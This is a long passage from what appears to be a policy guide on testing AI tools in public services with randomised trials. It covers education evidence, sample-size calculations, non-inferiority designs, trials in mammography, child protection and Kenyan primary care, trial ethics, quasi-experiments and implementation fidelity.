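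Other students have learned more with AI, even when tested without it. In a trial with 211 US undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it immediately afterwards and a week later. Results may differ because AI helps students when they use it to understand material and harms them when they use it to produce answers, but the evidence for this is only exploratory. Withholding answers doesn't reliably help either. In a trial with 199 US college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better than those who first got hints. A buyer can't tell from a tool's design whether people will learn from it, so somebody has to test users without the tool.

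Even when students are tested without AI, the results can be hard to interpret. Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who used ordinary sources. But they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with the other group's 5.8, so they may have learned less because they studied less.

Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor in a trial of almost 7,000 students, the largest RCT of a student tool in US schools that the review covers. They also randomly assigned students to one of two rules for moving on, the stricter of which required three correct answers in a row. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions, so its help displaced some of their practice, much as the software in Gujarat had displaced teaching. Under the stricter rule, students with the tutor did better on one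 question they had practiced, but not on the broader test. Given the size of the trial, this is fairly strong evidence that the tutor added little.

Teachers stayed in charge in the Sierra Leone study, setting the objectives and leading discussions. The result is large on Kraft's scale, but Google, which makes Gemini, helped to run the study. If the result is inflated as much as the average developer's study, the true effect would be about 0.15 SD, still well above average. Students who were already better at math gained more, so the tool may have widened the gap between them and weaker students.

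The last two trials had different results for weaker staff who were given AI. Tutor CoPilot helped most when the tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. In the Turkish trial (Sungu et al., 2026), exam scores fell among students whose teachers had performed below the median. One difference is that Tutor CoPilot gave specific advice during a session, while the Turkish teachers had a general chatbot and mostly used its materials with little revision. Weaker teachers may have been less able to spot poor material. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but their results are a good reason to doubt a vendor who promises that AI will help the weakest staff most. An agency can check this claim by ranking its caseworkers on past accuracy before a trial and reporting the results for the bottom half separately.

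Sungu and colleagues' trial also shows why a tool for staff has to be judged by its effect on the people they serve. The Turkish students became less motivated when their teachers used AI, even though the students did not know about it. In an English trial with 259 teachers, ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, or 31%, without making the lesson plans worse, but those measures would not detect a loss of motivation among students.

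### What other services can learn

An exam without AI is the obvious test for a school that wants students to be able to do math without help. In a benefits office, caseworkers may have the tool every day, so the accuracy of their decisions with it matters most. Their unaided skill still matters because they have to catch the tool's mistakes and take over if it fails. After six months, the agency could ask caseworkers who use the tool to decide a set of practice claims without it, and compare their results with those of colleagues who never had it. If the tool's users did as badly as Bastani's students, they would be less able to catch its mistakes. The agency would also find it harder to withdraw a bad tool quickly, so it would need more evidence before launch.

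Agencies should also avoid relying on a measure that the developer designed. Kraft reports that tests written by researchers or matched closely to a program often show effects two to four times as large as those on broad state tests. Such a test can show that students learned what the program taught, but not that they improved at math in general.

An evaluation can find a gain on one independent test and none on another. Walker and colleagues' review includes a quasi-experiment with 2,771 sixth-grade students on Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons. Students who used it scored 10.5 points higher on the state reading test but no higher on MAP, a widely used commercial test. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result and omit the second, so the agency should name its main outcome before the trial. For a benefits tool, that outcome should be how experienced staff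 rate decisions in a blind review, rather than a quality score from the vendor's dashboard.

Increased activity is not sufficient evidence of better outcomes either. ASSISTments is an online platform on which teachers assign problems and see how students did. In an eight-week trial with 874 US teachers, students whose teachers received AI summaries of their results started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not improve significantly. Similarly, AI could help caseworkers send more letters, or claimants finish more forms, without improving outcomes for claimants.

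In an office, it can be hard to see what a tool displaces. A chatbot that answers claimants' questions at midnight probably displaces a web search or nothing at all. If the agency uses the same chatbot to justify closing its phone line, the chatbot displaces conversations in which staff might have noticed that a claimant had misunderstood a question. Caseworkers who check an AI summary may spend less time reading the documents behind it. Before a trial, the agency should record how staff and claimants spend their time, so that it can see what the tool displaces.

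Early results can understate or overstate a tool's benefits. Cognitive Tutor seemed not to work until its second year. In an online economics course with 28,833 students in Türkiye, personalized messages from GPT-4o modestly raised midterm scores but had no significant effect on final exam scores. The benefit may have faded, or the messages may have changed who took the final. Students who received them were more likely to take it, and if the additional students were weaker, they would have lowered the group's average. An agency could have the same problem if a chatbot helped more people with complicated claims apply. The agency's error rate might stay the same even though more people were getting the right decision.

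### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

The trials in schools depended on standard tests, and most public services have no equivalent. Tens of millions of US students take these tests every year, and their scores predict how they will do as adults. Researchers can often use the scores without writing or marking a test themselves. Benefits offices can't use past decisions or appeals in the same way, because the decisions contain errors and few people appeal. The invented agency would need experts to review 6,400 decisions to detect a fall in errors from 10% to 8%. If two experts spent 15 minutes each on every decision, the review would take 3,200 hours.

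Courts are in a worse position because a judge who detains someone before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Experts who reread the file may disagree about the right decision, and no later event will show who was right.

Harm is also easier to repair in schools. A student who spends a term with a poor math program can usually catch up, although the slower progress through the grades in Peru suggests that some harm may last. Schools can therefore often let a trial run for a full year before looking at the results. An agency that did the same with a benefits tool might find at the end that the tool had caused families to lose their homes. The agency needs to check for serious harm throughout the trial and stop early if it finds any, even if it waits a year to measure the benefit.

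Averages are also a better measure in schools than in public benefits. Every student has a score, and a poor program may lower each score slightly. In public benefits, most people may notice no change while a few lose their whole income, and an average can hide those losses.

Many agencies can measure effects more precisely than schools can. The median trial in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's sample had 2,386 students, and students in the same class or school tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The invented agency handles 10,000 claims a month. Sims, Anders and colleagues report in *Experimental education research* that the full range of uncertainty in a typical school trial is 2.4 times as wide as the typical effect. They conclude that education researchers should mainly use experiments to test theories, and that quasi-experiments may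 often be better for choosing between programs. That advice is much less persuasive for an agency that can randomly assign thousands of claims and learn within weeks whether it decided them correctly.

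## Running a randomised trial in a working service

The hypothetical agency has plenty of claims for a good trial, but it must make some hard choices before it randomly assigns the first claim, and it can rarely change them afterwards.

### What to randomise

A trial can randomise claims, caseworkers or whole offices. Randomising claims needs the fewest cases. The software shows the tool's output on a random half of the claims and hides it on the rest, so every caseworker handles both kinds and differences in skill cancel out. The drawback is contamination, where the tool also affects the comparison group. A caseworker who sees the tool flag undeclared income on one claim may start checking for it on claims where the output is hidden, and the trial will then understate the tool's effect.

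Randomising by caseworker prevents most of this, although colleagues still talk to each other. Randomising by office makes sense when the tool changes how a whole office works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing the unit of randomisation according to how far the tool's influence can spread.

When a tool rations something scarce, randomising individual cases can make it look better than it is. Suppose the agency has ten investigators, and the tool moves the claims it flags to the front of their queue. If the lottery assigns individual claims, the flagged ones take investigators away from the comparison group, which then does worse than it would have without the tool. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, note that a trial of such a system should in principle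 randomise whole populations, which is difficult when the partner is a single agency.

### What to compare and what to measure

The comparison group should get the service as it would be without the AI. If the tool comes with a better screen, the agency could give that screen to both groups, since the Colorado trial suggested that a good screen may help by itself. Staff without the tool may also be using their own chatbots. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) warns that many trials may compare the AI they provide with AI that people have quietly adopted. An agency can find out whether this is happening by asking staff, if it promises not to punish honest answers. The paper also suggests adding a third group that gets a version the government could afford everywhere, such as one with a cheaper model.

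The trial needs one main outcome, because a useless tool tested on 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of a significant result on at least one. For the invented agency, the main outcome is the share of decisions that a blind review finds wrong. Wilder and Zhou caution against choosing a measure, such as how often people open health messages, only because the software already records it.

The trial should measure harm as well as total errors, because total errors can fall while wrongful refusals rise. The agency should count wrongful refusals, long delays and lost payments, and report them separately for groups such as claimants with foreign-language documents.

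### How many claims

To calculate the number of claims per group (or "arm"), the agency needs the error rate without the tool, p₁, and the rate it hopes for with the tool, p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets is the natural variation in the outcome. For a fall from 10% to 8%, n = 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 claims per arm. A fall to 9% would take about 13,500 per arm, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

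This is enough only if the lottery assigns claims. If it assigns caseworkers, the claims each one handles tend to have similar results, since some caseworkers are more careful than others, and 100 claims from one person tell the agency less than 100 claims from 100 people. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between caseworkers. The design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow, is

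1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of claims per caseworker. With 100 claims each and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The trial then needs about 9,560 claims per arm, or 96 caseworkers.

| Claims per caseworker | Design effect | Claims per arm | Caseworkers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 4,430 | 222 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 9,560 | 96 |
| 500 | 10.98 | 35,200 | 71 |

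Running the trial for longer helps less and less, because with an ICC of 0.02 the agency needs at least 65 caseworkers per arm however many claims each handles. If the ICC were 0.05, the trial with 100 claims per caseworker would need 191 caseworkers per arm, so the agency should estimate the ICC from past quality reviews before choosing a design. With 2,000 claims per office and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs 34 offices per arm.

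A vendor that randomises a few offices but analyses the claims as if they were independent will report far more certainty than the trial supports. Buyers can check for this by looking at how many offices or caseworkers were randomised, which matters more than the number of claims.

### Length, registration and stopping

If the lottery assigns claims, the agency receives the 6,400 it needs in about three weeks. It should still run the trial for longer, because staff need time to learn the tool and some harms, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal, take months to appear. Three months of claims followed by six months of tracking would be a reasonable plan.

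The registered plan should state the main outcome, the groups of claimants the agency will examine separately, and what will happen if the vendor updates the model. Medical researchers already have checklists for planning and reporting trials. CONSORT sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and its AI extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it. SPIRIT-AI does the same for trial plans. Both are written for clinical settings and tools that stay the same, so Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues have drafted 33 guidelines for trials of AI in any field.

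The plan also needs a rule for stopping early. If evaluators check the results five times at the 5% level and stop at the first significant one, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of showing a significant difference. A common solution is to stop early for benefit only if the evidence is overwhelming, for example if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 1,000.

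The rule for harm should be easier to trigger. Suppose that halfway through, with 1,600 claims in each arm, experts have found 80 wrongful refusals in the comparison group. A rule with a one in 100 risk of a false alarm would stop the trial at about 110 in the tool group. Someone independent of the vendor and the project team should see these counts and investigate each catastrophic case immediately.

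### Rolling out in random order

An agency that has decided to introduce a tool everywhere can still learn from the rollout by choosing at random the order in which offices get it. Suppose 12 offices will get the tool, three each quarter. In every quarter until the last, the agency compares offices that have the tool with offices that are still waiting. This design suits an agency that cannot train everyone at once, and managers often accept it more readily than a trial that leaves some offices without the tool.

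But the comparison group shrinks every quarter and then disappears, so a harm that takes a year to emerge may go unnoticed. Twelve offices are also too few to detect a small effect reliably, even though comparing each office with its own past adds some precision. The rollout is a test only if the agency is prepared to cancel the later stages.

### Testing whether a tool is no worse

Some tools are meant to save time or money without making decisions worse. An agency can test this with a non-inferiority trial, in which it decides in advance how much worse a result it would accept, known as the margin. The tool passes only if the whole range of plausible effects is better than the margin. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference does not confirm that decisions are no worse, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

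The invented agency would need about 14,100 claims per arm with a margin of one percentage point, but only 3,500 with a margin of two. A tool that was worse by just under one point would add nearly 1,200 wrong decisions a year, and one that was worse by just under two points would add almost 2,400. The agency should therefore state what it would gain in return for accepting more errors, such as enough staff time to clear a backlog.

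A bad tool is more likely to pass this kind of trial if the trial is run carelessly. For example, if half the caseworkers ignore the tool, the two groups' results will look more alike, whatever the tool's quality. Standards can also slip if the agency tests each new version only against the previous one. Three successive versions, each with an error rate 0.9 points higher than the last, would all fall within a one-point margin but together raise the error rate from 10% to 12.7%.

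### Mammography in Sweden

The best-known non-inferiority trial of AI in a public service took place in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

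The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The margin was 20%, so the upper end had to stay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that AI-supported reading is better, because despite the trial's size the result rests on only about 175 interval cancers.

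Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. The researchers had also analysed results from the first 80,033 women early, to check that detection had not declined.

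The benefit of the additional detections is uncertain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers were only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. A health service short of radiologists has good grounds to adopt the system, but the trial does not justify promising that it will save lives.

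### Child protection in two US counties

Grimon and Mills randomised households, so that teams could see the risk scores for some families and not for others. The trial ran for 17 months, and the average child in it was reported more than twice, so each family kept its group from one report to the next. Another trial of a similar tool randomised teams by the day, so a family reported twice could end up in both groups, making it hard to say which group a later injury belongs to.

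Even so, the lottery was difficult to maintain. Children moved between households, so the researchers randomised mothers and assigned children accordingly. In the sample used for hospital outcomes, changes in families still exposed 61 children in the comparison group to the score. The same social workers also decided cases with and without scores, and might have applied what they learned from the tool to cases without them. The researchers found no sign that the tool's effect shrank over time, or that comparison families did worse on days when more families had scores.

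The researchers took the outcome from statewide hospital records, which the agency did not produce. This is a major strength, because an agency's own counts of confirmed abuse depend on whom it chooses to investigate. The researchers also checked admissions for cancer and COVID, which a risk score should not affect, and found no difference between the groups. Teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it, but the researchers compared all families by the group the lottery had assigned them to, whether or not their team looked at the score. This intention-to-treat comparison preserves the balance between the groups.

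The evidence is still weaker than the headline suggests. In the January 2025 draft, the result for the overall index of harm only narrowly passed the 5% significance threshold, and it would fail the 0.5% threshold that Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues want for new causal claims. Injury admissions fell by an estimated 29% in the same draft, but the margin of error runs from about 6% to 51%. After registering their plan, Grimon and Mills decided to use hospital outcomes only for children reported in the trial's first year. They handled the change as researchers should, by disclosing it and repeating the analysis with everyone included, and the results were similar.

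A second trial strengthens the case but complicates it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence of wider racial gaps. But the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, whereas in the first trial high-scoring children did not receive more investigations or services. A child in foster care may be less likely to be reported again, so a fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. Another county could reasonably expect some benefit from such a tool, but it could not predict how many more children would be taken from their parents.

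### Penda's two studies

In the study that found fewer recorded errors, Penda Health introduced the tool in stages, randomly giving it to half the clinicians in each clinic from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The tool also ran during the comparison group's visits without showing its warnings, so Penda could see which ones those clinicians would have received. During the first month, Penda rewrote the code because the tool was responding too slowly in busy clinics. It then coached clinicians to act on the warnings.

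Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues started a separate randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients, randomised 103 clinicians, and added no incentives to use the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

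After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (range 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the result because patients were spread very unevenly. At one clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it. Comparing patients within the same clinic makes sense, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is a poor basis for claiming a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

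The notes were again better in the AI group, where reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this secondary result in its headline and reports in its summary that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. A health minister who read only the headline could miss what the trial was mainly designed to test.

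Several things could have hidden a real effect. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which left less room for improvement. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, and others may have learned from it during the earlier study. Of 1,000 serious warnings that experts reviewed, clinicians fully followed only 195. Hospital admissions and deaths, the outcomes that matter most, numbered 33, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

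In the trial, spending on antibiotics also fell by $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool. For a clinic network like Penda, the two studies together support using the tool to improve records and perhaps prescribing, but they do not prove that it makes patients healthier.

### Do models change too fast for trials?

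In a Brookings Institution commentary, *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue that randomised trials assume a stable product, while developers constantly change their models and users change how they work with them. A state that waits years for a result may learn about a version that no longer exists. According to CGD, the average AI trial in the main economics registry is planned to last 11.3 months, during which leading developers release more than three generations of models.

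Alicea and McCormick want quick tests of individual features first and large trials once the tool is stable. They present the quick tests as preparation for randomised trials, not a substitute for them. However, an AI tool may never become stable, so the large trial may never happen. That might be tolerable for a homework helper, but in a benefits office the tool's decisions would affect people in the meantime.

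An agency can also run an A/B test cheaply. This is a small randomised trial that assigns each user to one of two versions of a tool. Both versions could be worse than the old service, so the agency should include a third group without the tool.

It can also keep the lottery running when the model changes, and compare claims decided with each version against claims that staff decided without the tool in the same weeks. The invented agency receives enough claims to test a new version within a month, provided it can pay for experts to review 6,400 decisions. The objection is much stronger where outcomes take a year, as they often do in schools.

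The agency has to record the exact software version behind every decision. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, and the two did about equally well on interval cancers. A hospital with the newer version therefore has some reason to rely on the trial, provided its radiologists use the scores in the same way as those in the trial.

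A trial can also test a class of use, such as background checks on clinicians' notes, as at Penda. Many of the lessons about workload and trust will still apply after the model is replaced. If two quite different models have similar effects in the same workflow, a third that does as well on past cases will probably have similar effects too. CGD calls for such trials but says there is no settled good practice for them yet. A sudden change in what models can do, such as the addition of voice, could still make old results irrelevant.

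Outcomes that can be measured quickly can shorten a trial if researchers have checked them against slower ones. The agency can measure wrong decisions within weeks but lost homes only after months. It should follow at least one trial long enough to see whether fewer wrong decisions also mean fewer lost homes. The Penda studies show why, since notes improved in both without clear evidence of better health in either.

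An agency doesn't have to accept every update during a trial. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues advise fixing the model version where possible, and a contract can require the vendor to keep that version available. If a vendor says its product changes too quickly to test, that is also a reason not to use it to decide who gets benefits.

### The ethics of the lottery

A trial exposes some people to a tool that may harm them and withholds it from others it might help. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows whether people are better off with the tool or without it. That justification no longer holds if a silent run has already shown that the tool wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, and the agency should fix the tool before it randomises anyone. The justification also weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates, which is one reason for having a stopping rule.

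Withholding a tool is easiest to defend when the agency couldn't give it to everyone anyway. If the agency can train only half its staff this year, a lottery is at least as fair as starting with the offices whose managers asked first. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, social workers could still look up nearly all the information behind a hidden score, and the county made scores available for every family the day after the trial ended.

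Whether a trial can seek individual consent depends on the service. In the later Penda trial, staff asked patients for written consent before the visit, and 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients refused. The earlier study relied on the clinics' general consent form, because it used routine data and an ethics committee decided no further consent was needed. In child protection, asking is often impossible because a family may not know that anyone has reported them. UK government guidance encourages evaluation teams to consult an ethics committee while designing the study. An agency that cannot ask people individually should at least announce the trial publicly, let claimants request a decision without the tool where practical, and preserve everyone's right to reasons and an appeal.

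Wilder and Zhou add that researchers owe participants a trial that can produce useful evidence. A trial with 200 claims per arm exposes each participant to the same risks as a larger one, but will almost certainly fail to detect a fall from 10% to 8%. It is therefore harder to justify, even though it involves fewer people.

### When a lottery is impossible

Sometimes an agency can't randomise, because the law requires equal treatment in a way that rules out a lottery or because the tool is already in use everywhere. Agencies then tend to compare results before and after the launch, which can be very misleading. Suppose the error rate was 12%, 11% and 10% in the three years before the launch and 9.5% in the year after. The tool seems to have helped, because 9.5% is below the earlier average of 11%. But the rate was already falling by a percentage point a year and would have reached 9% if the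 trend had continued, so the tool may have made things slightly worse. Extending the earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series, is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, although nobody can be sure the trend would have continued.

Difference-in-differences uses offices without the tool to estimate what would have happened in the adopting offices if they had not adopted it. Suppose the error rate fell from 12% to 9% in offices that adopted the tool, and from 11% to 10% in offices that did not. The first group's rate fell by 3 percentage points and the second's by 1, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups' error rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The agency should check that the two rates changed in parallel for several years beforehand, and that the adopting offices did not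 also get new managers or more staff.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose the agency uses the tool only on claims worth more than $800 a month. Claims worth $810 and $790 are otherwise much alike, so if 9% of decisions are wrong just above the line and 11% just below, the tool probably accounts for the difference. The method fails if another rule also changes at $800, or if staff can adjust a claim's value to move it across the line. It also uses only the claims close to the cut-off. If those are 5% of the total, the agency gets 6,000 usable claims a year, and it would need more claims than a lottery would, because it also has to estimate how errors vary with the size of the claim.

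Grimon and Mills note that early studies of risk scores relied on such cut-offs. Their trial let them compare children across the whole range of risk, and the benefits appeared greatest for those with the highest scores. An agency that had studied only children near a cut-off in the middle of the scale could have missed most of the benefit.

Agencies get better quasi-experiments if they plan them before launch. The UK guidance suggests setting a cut-off in advance or staggering the rollout. For a staggered rollout, the agency also has to measure outcomes before the start date, including in offices that will get the tool later.

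## Checking whether the system is used as intended

A field trial measures what happens when an agency offers a tool to its staff. If the error rate does not fall, the tool may give bad advice, or staff may have barely used it. The agency should drop a tool that gives bad advice, but an unused one may only need a better interface or more staff training.

### What intended use means

Implementation fidelity is how closely a program's use in practice matches what its designers intended. In a 1998 review of prevention programs, Dane and Schneider divided it into five parts.

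| Part | Meaning | Question for the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Staff carry out the program as designed | Do caseworkers open the tool before they decide, or afterwards? |
| Amount of use | How much of the program people get, and how often | For what share of claims do they open it? |
| Quality of delivery | How well staff carry it out | Do they check a flag against the documents? |
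| Response of participants | Whether the people involved engage with it | Do caseworkers think the flags are worth reading? |
| Difference from usual practice | What sets the program apart from other services | Do they work differently from colleagues without the tool? |

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, count only the first two as fidelity itself. They argue that quality and response help explain why fidelity is high or low, as do the program's complexity and the training and feedback staff receive. They replace the fifth part with a search for the components the program needs in order to work.

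Specific instructions are easier to follow and to check. In a study that Carroll and colleagues cite, family doctors were almost twice as likely to report following detailed recommendations as vague ones. At the invented agency, an auditor could check whether caseworkers followed an instruction to open the tool before refusing any claim, but not whether they followed one to "use the tool where helpful".

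### How low use hides an effect

Suppose opening the tool cuts the share of wrong decisions by 5 percentage points, and caseworkers with access to it open it for 40% of their claims. The intention-to-treat effect, the average over all claims for which they could have used the tool, is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. A trial with about 3,200 claims per arm can detect a fall of that size, from 10% to 8%.

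If caseworkers open the tool for only 10% of claims, the effect is 0.5 points, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. The same sample-size formula now gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0860) / 0.005² ≈ 55,000 claims per arm

which is about 17 times as many, because an effect a quarter of the size needs roughly 16 times the sample. The agency would need 11 months of claims, and two experts reviewing each decision for 15 minutes would take about 55,000 hours in total. If the lottery assigned caseworkers instead of claims, the trial would have to be larger still.

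The agency would spend much less if it found out why staff don't open the tool and fixed that before the trial. The trial would then test the tool together with any training or reminders that got staff to use it, so the agency would have to provide the same support everywhere after launch.

### A bad tool or an unused one

Carroll and colleagues use the term "Type III error" for blaming a program when the problem was that staff did not carry it out. Usage records help an agency avoid this error. To get the effect per opened claim, the agency divides the intention-to-treat effect by the share of claims for which staff opened the tool, here 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. If staff in the comparison group opened the tool for 10% of their claims, the agency should instead divide by the difference in use, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

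Suppose a trial with 3,200 claims per arm finds an error rate of 10% in both groups. The margin of error on the difference between them is about plus or minus 1.5 points. Dividing that margin by the share of claims in which the system was used gives the largest effect of using it that the trial has not ruled out.

| Share of claims for which staff opened the tool | Effects per opened claim that the trial cannot rule out |
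|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 points better to 1.8 points worse |
| 40% | 3.7 points better to 3.7 points worse |
| 10% | 15 points better to 15 points worse |

If use was 80%, the agency can be fairly confident that the tool does not deliver the 5-point improvement. If it was 10%, the trial provides almost no evidence about the tool's advice, although it shows that the agency gained little by making the tool available in this way.

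The division works only if access to the tool has no effect on claims for which staff don't open it. That assumption fails if caseworkers apply what they learn from the tool to other claims. The result also applies only to the claims for which staff chose to open the tool. Suppose these are the hardest 40%, with an error rate of 20% without the tool. The other 60% must then have an error rate of about 3.3%, so making staff open the tool for every claim could not cut the overall error rate by 5 points.

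Within the group given the tool, comparing claims where caseworkers opened it with claims where they didn't is simpler but can badly mislead. If careful caseworkers open the tool more often, their claims will contain fewer errors even if the tool is useless. But if staff mainly open it when they are stuck, a good tool can look harmful. To learn whether more use would help, the agency could randomly choose which caseworkers get reminders and coaching, then compare everyone chosen with everyone not chosen.

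### How much implementation matters

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from programs for children and teenagers, such as mentoring and drug prevention. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) drew on 483 studies pooled in five earlier reviews and 59 more that measured implementation directly. They concluded that average effects were at least two to three times as large when staff implemented a program carefully. Among mentoring programs, for instance, the average effect was 0.18 standard deviations where someone monitored implementation and 0.06 where nobody reported doing so.

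In 45 of the 59 additional studies (76%), better implementation was associated with significantly better results on at least half of the outcomes. Programs often had good results with implementation levels of around 60%, so perfect implementation was not necessary. Few programs exceeded 80%, and no study recorded 100% for everyone delivering the program.

The review's most dramatic figure comes from a study of 46 drug prevention programs, and it deserves the least weight. The programs had an average effect of 0.02 SD, which researchers estimated would have been 0.24 SD with consistent, intensive delivery and no competing services for the comparison group. The higher figure is a statistical projection, not an observed result, and it compares the programs with no service instead of the usual one.

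Even the two-to-threefold difference may not be due to implementation. A school that runs a mentoring program well may also have a better head teacher and more stable staff, so its students might have done better than others even without the program. A program that pays someone to monitor delivery may also be better funded in other ways. Durlak and DuPre acknowledge that the research relied on naturally occurring differences, and they ask for experiments. An agency should still treat poor implementation as a likely explanation for a disappointing result, but it has no basis for promising that doubling a system's use will double its benefit.

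The review gives strong reasons to look beyond the average. Staff or sites in the same study commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. Eight studies also found that implementation deteriorated over periods from a few days to a year, although it improved from year to year in some large programs. An average of 40% use could mean that every caseworker opens the tool for two claims in five, or that two in five caseworkers always use it and the rest have given up. In the second case, retraining everyone would waste a lot of time.

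### The 5 percent problem

Low use can go unnoticed when a vendor reports results only for people who used its product a lot. Laurence Holt described this problem in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). A study by researchers at Khan Academy, a math practice website, covered 99 school districts and reported an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for students who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students used it that much.

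Studies of three competing products reported effects of 0.20 SD (DreamBox), 0.22 SD (i-Ready) and 0.14 SD (IXL), again for students who followed the recommendations. Holt says a similarly low share of students did so, and Horn (2024) puts the share at roughly 5% for each product in *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*.

If Khan Academy raised the scores of 4.7% of students by 0.26 SD and did nothing for the others, the average effect would be 0.012 SD. A trial would need about 105,000 students per arm to detect it, even if it randomized individual students. The other 95% probably learned something from the time they spent on it, so the true average may be higher, but a district that budgeted for 0.26 SD would still greatly overestimate the benefit.

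It is also uncertain whether the site caused the gain among the heavy users. Hilary Yamtich, a math teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, told Holt that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use it. Such students might have done just as well with paper worksheets. But Ken Koedinger, who studies educational technology at Carnegie Mellon University, says there is solid evidence that more practice leads to more learning. Korbey (2025) reports that, according to educators and experts, most US students get too little practice in class. Getting more students to practice is therefore a sensible aim, though we cannot tell from the vendors' figures how much it would achieve.

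Students may have good reasons for avoiding the software. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the nonprofit WestEd, watched one program tell a student to "isolate the variable" without offering a way to look up "isolate." In another classroom, students rarely watched the explanatory videos because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points for it. But the Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences, so a district that only tells students to use the software more is probably addressing the wrong people.

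Some districts could pay vendors only for the time students spend using their products. That would avoid paying for idle licenses, but it would also reward vendors for keeping students on the screen. Raymond Pierce of the Southern Education Foundation, a nonprofit, would prefer to pay only for growth in achievement. A simpler first step is to require every reported effect to come with the number of people who had access and the share who reached the recommended level of use. The same rule would suit public agencies, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot pilot sent only about one prompt a week.

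### Eye screening in Thailand

Sometimes staff are willing to use a system as intended, but their workplace prevents it. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be checked for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Results could take ten weeks. Google had built a model that detected signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

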